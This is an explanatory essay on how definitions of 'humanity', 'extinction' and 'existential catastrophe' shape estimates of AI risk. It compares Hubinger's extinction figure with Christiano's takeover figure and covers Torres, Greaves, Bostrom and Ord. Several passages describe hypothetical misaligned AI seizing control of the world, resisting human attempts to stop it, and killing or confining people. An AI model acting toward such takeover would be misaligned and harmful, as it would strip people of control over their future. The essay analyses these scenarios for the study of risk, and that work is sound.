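# How definitions of humanity and extinction change estimates of existential risk from AI, and the priorities built on them

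## What is being estimated when someone gives a probability of doom?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's future. Human extinction is one such event. People who work on AI or write about it often express the danger as a single percentage, informally called p(doom), but there is no agreed definition of "doom". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, found that some people who use the term mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

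In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction from AI within the next decade at above 10%. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Hubinger was replying on X to a colleague who had just resigned in protest, and affirmed that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reprints the post in full.

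Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and two months before the lecture he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or shortly after it, but his definition of a takeover doesn't include deaths. He said that even if people lived, a takeover would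 be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

Hubinger was estimating the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and Christiano the chance that humans lose control of the world within three. Neither estimate supports the other or counts against it. Someone who thinks AI would leave people alive after taking over could consistently put takeover by 2029 at 40% and extinction by 2036 at 2%. Someone who expects no superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) before 2032, but expects it to be lethal when it comes, could just as consistently put takeover by 2029 at 1% and extinction by 2036 at 60%.

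Reporters had already treated the two kinds of warning as one in September. On joining the OpenAI board, Christiano wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented the statement as support for Hubinger's warning. The statement partly supports that reading because it also mentioned deaths. According to a Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), Christiano expected that building superintelligence without much stronger alignment would mean losing control of it permanently, and that most people might well die as a result. But if nine in ten people died, some 800 million would be left, and the extinction Hubinger warned of would not have happened.

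### The parts of an estimate

What a probability of doom means depends on who counts as humanity, what must happen to them, how permanent it must be, by what date, from what cause, and whether the person giving it assumes that somebody builds advanced AI. Neither Hubinger nor Christiano specified all six.

Deciding who counts as human is harder if people's genetically engineered descendants, or minds copied from human brains into computers, are still around after the last ordinary human has died. The answer seems obvious if one imagines an empty planet instead.

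A probability of doom can include many outcomes that are neither extinction nor takeover. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Christiano, via the news site Gizmodo, as seeing a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI ends your normal life within a year, because you are dead or enslaved or have suffered collateral damage. Christiano also told the Toronto audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident". This is a claim about individuals. It would be true of any listener who was more likely to die that way than from any other cause, such as heart disease, even if humanity were certain to survive.

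A takeover, unlike extinction, can be temporary. Christiano set no minimum length for a takeover when he defined it at the lecture, whereas in September he had written "irreversible". If people won back control after twenty years, that would still count as a takeover, but not as an irreversible loss of control.

Scribner separates two broad causes, humans turning very powerful AI into a weapon and humans losing control of it. Hubinger did not specify how AI would kill everyone, according to the BBC report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). If a terrorist group used an obedient AI system to design a plague that killed everyone, that would arguably count as AI killing all humans, though it would not be an AI takeover. Hubinger went on to write that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence,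 so he probably had loss of control in mind.

Dates do more to the numbers than one might expect. A week after the lecture Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked for a figure for takeover. Christiano, who Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board, answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". Next to Hubinger's "above 10%" this looks like much the same level of worry. But if a danger has the same chance p of striking in each year, the chance that it strikes within n years is

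1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A constant risk of 10% a year comes to 27% over three years and 65% over ten. A total of 10% over ten years needs only about 1% a year. Hubinger's figure is a minimum, so the gap between the two yearly rates may well be smaller than tenfold, and the rates are for different events. The constant rate is also a simplification. Christiano told the Toronto audience that much of the three-year risk lies further out, so his three-year figure would be above 27%.

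The last part, the person's assumptions, is the easiest to lose in retelling. Wells reports that at the lecture Christiano called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. He hoped the true risk was lower because he hoped governments would slow development. On Patel's podcast he made the same distinction for a single year, giving roughly 10% overall and "significantly more than a 10% risk" if developers go full speed ahead. Wilkins applied the coin flip to "the next year or so", but Wells's three years seems more likely to be right, since "significantly more than a 10% risk" would be an odd way to describe a one-year risk of 50%.

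Maxwell altered Hubinger's figure in a different way, by adding a condition. The article opens by saying that the 10% holds "without proper safeguards", a phrase that does not appear in Hubinger's post. This condition makes the figure a warning about what happens if nobody acts. Hubinger's own estimate of more than 10% presumably already allows for the safeguards he expects people to adopt, which makes it considerably more alarming.

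Some estimates are conditional from the start. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk. They believe that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They do not say that extinction will probably happen, since they also argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. To get from their claim to an overall probability one has to multiply. Leaving aside other routes to extinction,

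P(extinction) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction, if someone builds it)

Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in the period, and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does, gives a p(doom) of 9%. Someone who swaps those two probabilities also gives 9%, but the two disagree about how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how dangerous it would be, and therefore about much of what matters for policy.

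### When one number cannot exceed another

*Literal extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. An *AI takeover* means that AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world, whether or not people die. Christiano described something similar, but required only that the systems pursue goals and that nobody be able to stop them. *Disempowerment* is broader. It means that humans lose, suddenly or gradually, the ability to decide what happens to them and to the world, whether or not an AI system ends up ruling. *Existential catastrophe* differs from these terms because whether an event qualifies depends on how much of the future's value it destroys, and philosophers have set different thresholds.

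Only one rule of probability is needed to relate such events. If every case of event A is also a case of event B, then A cannot be more likely than B. The chance of B is the chance of A plus the chance of all the cases of B that are not A, and that second amount cannot be less than zero:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B but not A)

For example, suppose someone thinks about the next ten years and divides the possibilities into 100 equally likely futures:

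- in 6, AI systems take over and everyone dies;
- in 14, AI systems take over and people survive;
- in 2, someone uses AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone, with no takeover;
- in 8, people gradually lose the ability to steer events, with no takeover and no extinction;
- in 70, none of this happens.

Takeover happens in 20 of these futures, and 6 of those also end in extinction. The second number could not have been larger than the first, whatever this person believed. Disempowerment happens in 28 futures, which include the takeovers and the gradual cases. This count excludes the pathogen because it leaves nobody to hold or lack power. Every takeover is a case of disempowerment, so the disempowerment count must be at least as large as the takeover count.

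Extinction happens in 8 futures. The rule doesn't determine whether extinction or takeover is more likely, because the two only partly overlap. In 14 futures AI takes over but spares people, and in 2 a pathogen causes extinction without a takeover. This person finds takeover more likely than extinction, but someone who trusted engineers to keep AI under control and feared engineered plagues could consistently think the opposite.

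The probability of existential catastrophe depends on what the person values. It is 8% if only extinction would destroy most of the future's potential value, and 30% if all four kinds of bad future would. It could be lower than 8% for someone who thinks conscious AI successors would carry on what matters. Someone could therefore honestly give a p(doom) of 8%, 20%, 28% or 30% without changing their beliefs about what will happen.

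The rule applies to dates as well. Every takeover by 2029 is also a takeover by 2036, so anyone who accepts a 50% chance of takeover for three years of all-out development has to accept at least 50% for ten years of it. The rule also applies to the difference between being able to do something and doing it. On a strict reading, the CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* refers to the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone. That chance must be at least as high as the chance that AI actually kills everyone, which is what Hubinger's own words more naturally describe.

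Christiano's own one-year figures are consistent with the rule. He gave about 20% for misaligned AI ending a person's normal life and about 10% for takeover. Nearly any takeover would presumably disrupt normal life, and so would many lesser disasters. But the rule applies only to estimates that one person makes under one set of assumptions. Hubinger's probability of extinction could be higher than Christiano's probability of takeover without breaking it, even over the same ten years, because the two men may expect different things.

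### Facts, values and wording

Two people who give different probabilities may disagree about facts, such as whether AI systems that took over would keep humans alive, or about values, such as whether a world of flourishing artificial successors would be a loss. They may also just be using a word differently. A simple test is to ask both for the probability of the same fully specified event, such as there being no living *Homo sapiens* on 1 January 2037, whatever the cause and whatever anyone builds in the meantime. If their answers are still far apart, they disagree about facts. They could agree on this and every other such question and still disagree about values, because that dispute is about which outcomes deserve to be called catastrophes.

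It is often impossible to tell whether two estimates differ because of different views of the danger or different definitions of doom, even when both come from the same person. Bensinger and colleagues quote two remarks by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. In one he called 10% a reasonable figure for the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". In the other, from April 2024, he put the risk "of the existential threat" at more than 50%. The second remark, as quoted, includes no time frame or description of the threat, so Hinton may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have been talking about something broader than extinction.

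## Who counts as humanity?

When Hinton spoke of AI that would "wipe out humanity", he presumably meant that it would kill every living person. Philosophers who write about existential risk often use "humanity" for a larger group, which on some definitions would include the AI that killed those people.

Someone who counts only *Homo sapiens* as humanity should put the probability of extinction at least as high as they would if they also counted our descendants, because the wider group dies out only if *Homo sapiens* does too.

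### From one species to all intelligent life

The narrowest wording is in EA Forum's *Human extinction*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site: "the destruction of all members of the species Homo sapiens". Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, points out that in scientific usage a human is any member of the genus *Homo*, including *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis*. Every species in the genus except *Homo sapiens* is extinct, so the two definitions now cover the same individuals. They differ only when applied to prehistory or to a future in which a new species of *Homo* exists.

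The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" more broadly, to cover both *Homo sapiens* and "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", including non-biological ones (quoted in Torres, 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*). (A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake.) Their definition would include genetically engineered people and minds copied into computers, but it is less clear that an AI system trained from scratch would be a descendant.

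Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but does not require members of "humanity" to resemble humans. If we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, Ord writes, "the term ‘humanity’ in my definition should be taken to include them". A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Ord explains that humans are the only moral agents we know of, and that without them nothing would push the world towards what is best. Convergence Analysis, a group that researches existential risk, reproduces this explanation.

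Nick Bostrom, who did much to establish the study of existential risk, defines humanity most widely, as "Earth-originating intelligent life". He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". If people changed themselves so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, he writes, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe".

The wider definitions are not neatly nested. An AI system that plans brilliantly but experiences nothing would probably count as intelligent life for Bostrom, while Greaves and MacAskill could deny that it has moral status. Torres, a philosopher and critic of Bostrom and Ord, argues that if human extinction means that humanity existed at one time and not at a later time, then a superintelligence that killed all of us and took our place would not have caused human extinction in Bostrom's sense of "humanity".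 Torres compares such an event to genocide rather than omnicide, the murder of everyone. Bostrom can still call it an existential catastrophe, because his definition of existential risk also covers the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development, but whether it qualifies would then depend on what the AI goes on to do.

Finneron-Burns disagrees with Bostrom and Ord, arguing that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it can end while *Homo sapiens* lives on. In one of her cases, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human life is wretched, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. She concludes that humanity has ended in all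 three cases, and that it would also end if computers running copies of human minds replaced us, however cultured and happy the copies were. Following Bernard Williams, she insists on bodies because we feel kinship with our own kind, so it matters to us who makes the art and the discoveries, though it may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos.

Her cases do show that a headcount misses something. Even biologically, one surviving couple would be too few, since Torres cites estimates that a population needs somewhere between 150 and 40,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to persist. But her definition would be very hard to use in forecasting. Eight billion miserable people would count as extinct under it, so forecasters would have to agree on how much misery amounts to extinction.

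### When a species disappears without dying out

A species can end by dying out without descendants, as the dodo did, or by changing over generations until biologists give its descendants a new name. Biologists call the second kind of ending pseudoextinction, or phyletic extinction, and they call the gradual transformation of a whole lineage anagenesis. Pseudoextinction doesn't require anyone to die early. Every child belongs to the same species as its parents, and biologists draw the line between the old species and the new one afterwards.

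Conservationists already face a version of the problem, because breeding programmes and synthetic biology can alter the genes of the animals they are meant to save. *The ethics of species extinctions* explains that conservationists then have to decide both whether the resulting population is still the same species, which affects whether the original counts as extinct, and whether that matters morally.

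*Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) uses pseudoextinction to argue against equating existential catastrophe with the end of *Homo sapiens*. If we evolved over millions of years into a wiser, healthier and more altruistic species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but hardly anyone would call it a disaster. Torres called this the Problem of Good Extinction. The Problem of Bad Extinction is an objection to Bostrom's definition. In this scenario, somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist, and the upload copies itself. The copies become superintelligent, kill everyone and build a thriving civilisation across the cosmos. Bostrom's definition would not count this as an existential catastrophe, because Earth-originating intelligent life would be flourishing, even though every human had been killed.

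Torres tentatively proposed solving both problems by defining the group as our current population "or any future population that we care about". This definition gives the intuitive answer in each case, but it makes the probability of an existential catastrophe depend on whom the forecaster cares about.

Later Torres separated the kinds of extinction instead. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction*, says there are at least six, and defines the three that matter most for arguments about AI:

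- *Terminal extinction*: *Homo sapiens* dies out and never returns.
- *Final extinction*: *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction*: we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres describes a fourth kind, phyletic extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* becomes a new posthuman species. Torres's definition of "terminal" extinction in that comment already requires that we leave no successors. The show notes to Futures Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* add premature extinction to the list.

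An engineered plague that killed everyone would be both terminal and final. In Torres's example, an AI kills everyone to turn the planet into paperclips. That extinction would be terminal but not final, because the AI would be our successor. It would also be normative, because no one hoped our successors would build a universe of paperclips. If we slowly gave way to conscious posthumans with good lives, the extinction would only be terminal.

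Torres criticised a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published in May 2023. Its signatories, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for making it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI". Torres argued that many prominent signatories care only about final and normative extinction and would welcome some forms of terminal extinction. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) goes further, concluding that "I oppose human extinction" means nothing until the speaker explains which kind.

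The ambiguity in "humanity" seems to matter little for the outcome that people warning about AI usually describe, in which a misaligned AI kills everyone and then does nothing worthwhile. People who count only *Homo sapiens* as humanity and people who would include worthy successors both oppose that outcome. The ambiguity matters much more when people say what they want to happen instead. Someone who hopes *Homo sapiens* will still be here in ten thousand years and someone who hopes something better will replace it could have signed the same statement against extinction. Whether the second hope is reasonable depends on whether artificial successors could be as valuable as we are.

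### Greaves's two corrections

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts from the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and finds two problems with it.

Humanity will go extinct eventually, if only because the universe will run down. If people lasted as long as the laws of physics permit, their end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. The definition therefore needs the word "premature", so that it covers only early extinction. Greaves does not specify how early extinction must be to count as premature, which could cause problems in principle. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* that the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years. The vagueness hardly matters for forecasts about AI, because extinction by 2036 or 2100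 would be premature by any standard.

Greaves's other correction, which matters a great deal for AI, is that we should not worry about the disappearance of the species as such. She argues that *Homo sapiens* evolving into something else would not in itself be a cause for concern. If engineered posthumans, AI systems or a mutated competitor species replaced us, that need not be a catastrophe either, from a point of view that gives humans no special weight, provided the newcomers had the properties that make humans special. She names two such properties: a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals have, which she treats as a matter of sentience, and the intelligence to develop technology, raise living standards and perhaps settle other planets.

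Instead of "the human species", Greaves refers to life that began on Earth, and arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". She uses "Earth-originating" rather than "on Earth" because the loss depends on life's origin rather than its location. If Earth became uninhabitable after people had built equally good lives on other planets, there would be no catastrophe of the relevant kind. And if everyone on Earth died while an unrelated alien civilisation survived elsewhere, the aliens' survival would not make our loss any smaller.

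Greaves's important addition to Bostrom's phrase is "sentient". Suppose someone puts the chance that AI kills and replaces us at 6%, and thinks the replacements are as likely to be sentient as not. If intelligent life of any kind counts as humanity, none of that 6% is extinction. On Greaves's wording about 3% is, and if only *Homo sapiens* counts, all of it is. Nobody has a reliable test for sentience in machines, so this person can't expect evidence to settle the 3% figure soon.

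The word "intelligent" also needs interpretation. Torres asked in 2015 whether intelligent life would survive a volcanic winter that killed all humans but spared the chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are intelligent in some sense, but Greaves's reasons suggest a stricter standard, something like the ability to develop technology.

Greaves sees problems with even the corrected definition. In a footnote, she allows that AI without sentience could replace us and then create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. This need not be a catastrophe, even though no intelligent, sentient life would exist for a time. Her main objection is that a definition based on extinction leaves out disasters that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. Including those requires asking how much value an event destroys.

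### One record of survival, two answers

The choice of group can change an estimate of extinction risk even when the risk is unrelated to AI. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) examined how likely natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are to wipe out humanity in a given year. Nobody can measure this risk directly, because humans have never gone extinct, but they probably wouldn't have survived this long if the yearly risk were high.

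If the yearly probability of extinction is a constant m, the chance of surviving T years in a row is

(1 − m)ᵀ

The next step is to choose a cut-off. Suppose we reject any value of m that would have given us less than a 1 in 10 chance of lasting as long as we have. The largest value that we keep satisfies

(1 − m)ᵀ = 0.1

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.1, which is about −2.3. For very small m, ln(1 − m) is almost exactly −m. So

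m ≈ 2.3 / T

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which puts m below about 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers that bound to about 1 in 870,000. The table also includes two intermediate starting points from the paper and a much stricter cut-off, which rejects a value of m only if it would have given us a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long.

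| Where the count starts | Years survived | Yearly risk below (cut-off 1 in 10) | Yearly risk below (cut-off 1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, older Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

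Counting the whole genus as human, rather than only our species, lowers the bound tenfold, while switching from the loose cut-off to the very strict one raises it only sixfold. The bound therefore depends more on who counts as human than on whether one wants modest confidence or near certainty.

The genus has the better survival record because it could lose species without ending. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. Both count as extinctions if we count by species, but as part of an unbroken run if we count by genus. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that our own lineage probably drove some of the other species to extinction. If so, a more capable relative replaced them, and that loss is missing from a count by genus.

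Both bounds can be true, since a risk below 1 in 870,000 is also below 1 in 87,000. But the longer record applies to *Homo sapiens* only if earlier humans faced much the same natural risk as we do. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives only the lower figure, the one for the genus. It also cites a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that this figure does not account for how old hazards might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation.

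Only a species that has survived can count the years it has lasted, which could bias the argument. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. If that ability arrives by a single chance step, correcting for the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if an early arrival was almost impossible, which they consider implausible.

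The method can't put an upper limit on the risk from anything new. It covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over the whole 200,000 years, and our ancestors lived with neither nuclear weapons nor advanced AI in that time. The paper uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the most cautious bound in the table. Hubinger's 10% over ten years implies an annual risk roughly 900 times the 1 in 87,000 figure, but the long record of survival is not evidence against his estimate.

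### If intelligence evolved again

Once "humanity" includes all intelligent life that originates on Earth, the death of every human might be only an interruption. Some other animal's descendants could become as intelligent as we are. Vasco Grilo, in a commentary on Greaves's paper, argues that if this is likely, human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. He estimates that a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago, which ended the age of the dinosaurs, would have only about a 0.05% chance of being existential. The figure comes from

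e^(−1000/132) ≈ 0.0005

This is the chance that no new intelligent species appears within 1,000 million years, if the average wait for one is 132 million years.

The result depends almost entirely on that average. With an average of a billion years, the same formula would give 37%, and with ten billion, 90%. We have very little evidence for estimating a typical waiting time, because we know of only one species on Earth that has developed advanced technology, and we could not have found ourselves on a planet where none had.

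The cause of extinction also matters. Grilo makes an exception for extinction by advanced AI. AI systems that had killed everyone might well remain, using the land and energy that a new species would need and able to stop any rival. Biological causes differ in how much other life they would destroy. A virus that infected only humans would leave the other apes alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a 2024 warning from leading biologists about "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms with the opposite molecular handedness to all existing life, which might evade the immune systems of humans, other animals and plants. An outbreak could leave far fewer species from which a new intelligent one might evolve.

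One can also accept that intelligence would return but deny that this would save humanity. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of a substitute species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity", even though that species would be intelligent and come from Earth. For this reason, Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants". It accepts the odd result that an existential catastrophe might then not be very bad, if whoever came next did well.

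## What has to be lost for an event to count as existential?

The easiest definitions to use in forecasts specify how many people remain. For literal extinction the number is zero, so a forecaster has to consider whether anyone might survive in a submarine or on a remote island, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which forecasters and subject experts tried to persuade one another, used threshold extinction instead. Participants gave the probability that the human population would fall below 5,000 by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

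Anything that causes literal extinction by some date also causes threshold extinction by that date, so the probability of threshold extinction can't be lower. It is probably only slightly higher, because few disasters would kill all but one person in 1.6 million and then stop. The cut-off is still somewhat arbitrary, because estimates of a viable population vary widely, and 4,000 survivors might repopulate the Earth while 6,000 might slowly die out.

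A disaster that killed most people would not count under either definition. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that supports excluding such disasters. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and only the war that killed everyone would end human history. But this argument depends on the survivors rebuilding. If the 80 million people left could never do so, the 99% war might destroy almost as much of the future as extinction would.

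The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later allowed for that possibility. Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, announced a study in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger tried to work out why they disagreed. For this study an "existential catastrophe" was either extinction or *unrecoverable collapse*. Collapse meant that at least one of two conditions would begin before 2100 and hold without a break for at least a million years:

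- world output below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars;
- a human population below 1 million.

World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the economy would have to shrink by about 99%, to below $1 trillion, to meet the output condition. That could happen even if hundreds of millions of people survived. If 500 million people each produced $1,500 worth of goods a year, total output would be $750 billion, and the collapse would count if it lasted. If a billion equally poor people survived, output would be $1.5 trillion, which is too high to meet the condition.

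A million years is several times longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed, so nobody will ever score these forecasts. The numbers are still useful because people who give different probabilities of collapse are at least answering the same question.

All of these definitions leave out disasters in which people and the economy survive. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper on priorities for the long-term future, gives the example of a misaligned superintelligence that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas. If it kept two million people alive and ran a booming economy, there would be no extinction and no collapse.

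### From survival to potential

Philosophers had included cases like this from the start. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss had to be permanent, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not qualify. Bostrom wrote that it would be horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover.

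Bostrom sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", his term for beings with much greater capacities than ours. A shriek produces posthumans of a narrow and mostly undesirable kind, and in a whimper a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. So even in 2002, under Bostrom's classification, a world of healthy, ordinary humans could count as an existential disaster if they could never become posthuman.

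His 2013 definition has two parts. An existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of that, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". ÓhÉigeartaigh still used this wording in a 2025 review. Bostrom also replaced the four noises with four classes built around *technological maturity*, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable:

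- *Human extinction*: humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- *Permanent stagnation*: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- *Flawed realisation*: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- *Subsequent ruination*: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them.

Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation includes "plateauing", in which technology levels off somewhat above today's level and stays there. A billion years of comfortable life with the technology of 2050 would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. His definition depends on values only for outcomes in which somebody survives. He counts every premature extinction, even one that some theories of value would regard as relatively benign, and says explicitly that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered.

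Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested such definitions on totalitarian regimes. In their Example A, a regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought most of the damage happened much earlier, when the regime became permanent, and under Bostrom's definition that is when the catastrophe occurs.

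Example B is the same as Example A, except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. They argued that Bostrom's definition doesn't settle this case. If humanity did escape, the loss of potential wasn't permanent, but it would be strange to exclude a regime that we should try to avoid for exactly the same reasons as the one in Example A. They thought the problem was that "potential isn't binary", and proposed calling an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large share of expected value. By value they meant whatever we care about and want in the world.

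Five years later, in *The Precipice*, Ord went back to defining existential catastrophe by lost potential. He divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. By unrecoverable collapse he means a world without civilisation, but unlike the Forecasting Research Institute, he gives no figures for population or output. In a talk about the book, he called the two outcomes with survivors "a world in ruins" and "a world in chains".

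Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's statement "I leave the thresholds vague", although he adds that most of our potential must be lost, with very little remaining. Ord explicitly includes cases with a remote chance of recovery, so Example B would count. Convergence Analysis would write "the vast majority" of potential into the definition so that no one thinks the destruction has to be complete.

Under Ord's definition, an event can be an existential catastrophe without looking like one at the time. If our potential far exceeds what we have now, permanently giving up on further technology would qualify. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who suffers nothing at the time. He also dates a delayed disaster to the point of no return. If AI systems irreversibly took control in 2095 and the last human died in 2120, Ord would count an existential catastrophe this century,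 but the correct answer to the tournament's question about 2100 could still be that no extinction had occurred.

### Greaves's formula

Greaves developed the expected-value definition in the 2023 working paper, which became an article in the journal *The Monist* in 2024. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. If the only possibilities are a future worth 100 units and a future worth nothing, and they are equally likely, the expected value is 50 units.

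She measures an event against the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The event is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a certain fraction of the expected value that extinction would remove:

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

The symbols mean the following:

- V is the value of a complete possible history of the world.
- p is the set of probabilities that the available evidence supports, so E[V, p] is the expected value as things stand.
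- C is the event in question, and p_C is what the probabilities become on the supposition that C happens.
- X is immediate, painless extinction, and p_X is what the probabilities become on the supposition that X happens.
- α is the fraction, between 0 and 1, that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The left-hand side is the value lost through the event, and the expression in brackets is the value lost through extinction. Extinction is assumed to be painless, presumably so that the expression counts only the lost future and not the suffering of dying. Taking a difference also removes any value that doesn't depend on us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

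For example, suppose the expected value of all history is 120 units, and 20 of those belong to distant aliens. Extinction would cost 100. Now suppose AI systems seize control of the world. There is a 70% chance that they keep control for good and confine people to one small region, which gives a human future worth 5 units. There is a 30% chance that people regain control and go on to a future worth the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is

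20 + (0.7 × 5) + (0.3 × 100) = 53.5

The takeover causes a loss of 120 − 53.5 = 66.5 units. This is an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5, because the loss only has to exceed 50, but not if α is 0.9, because it then has to exceed 90.

The value given to each outcome can matter as much as α. Someone who thought that contented people in one small region would preserve most of what is worth having might value that future at 60 units instead of 5. The loss would then be 28 units, so the takeover would not count as existential at either setting of α, even though this person agrees about every probability.

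The choice of α matters more if middling outcomes are common. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom as saying that his concept is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If almost every possible event leaves the future either nearly intact or nearly worthless, then the same events count as existential whether α is 0.5 or 0.9. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that outcomes probably don't divide so sharply, and questions why only drastic losses should get attention. An event that permanently made the future 5% worse would never count as existential, although 5% of a very large future could be an enormous loss.

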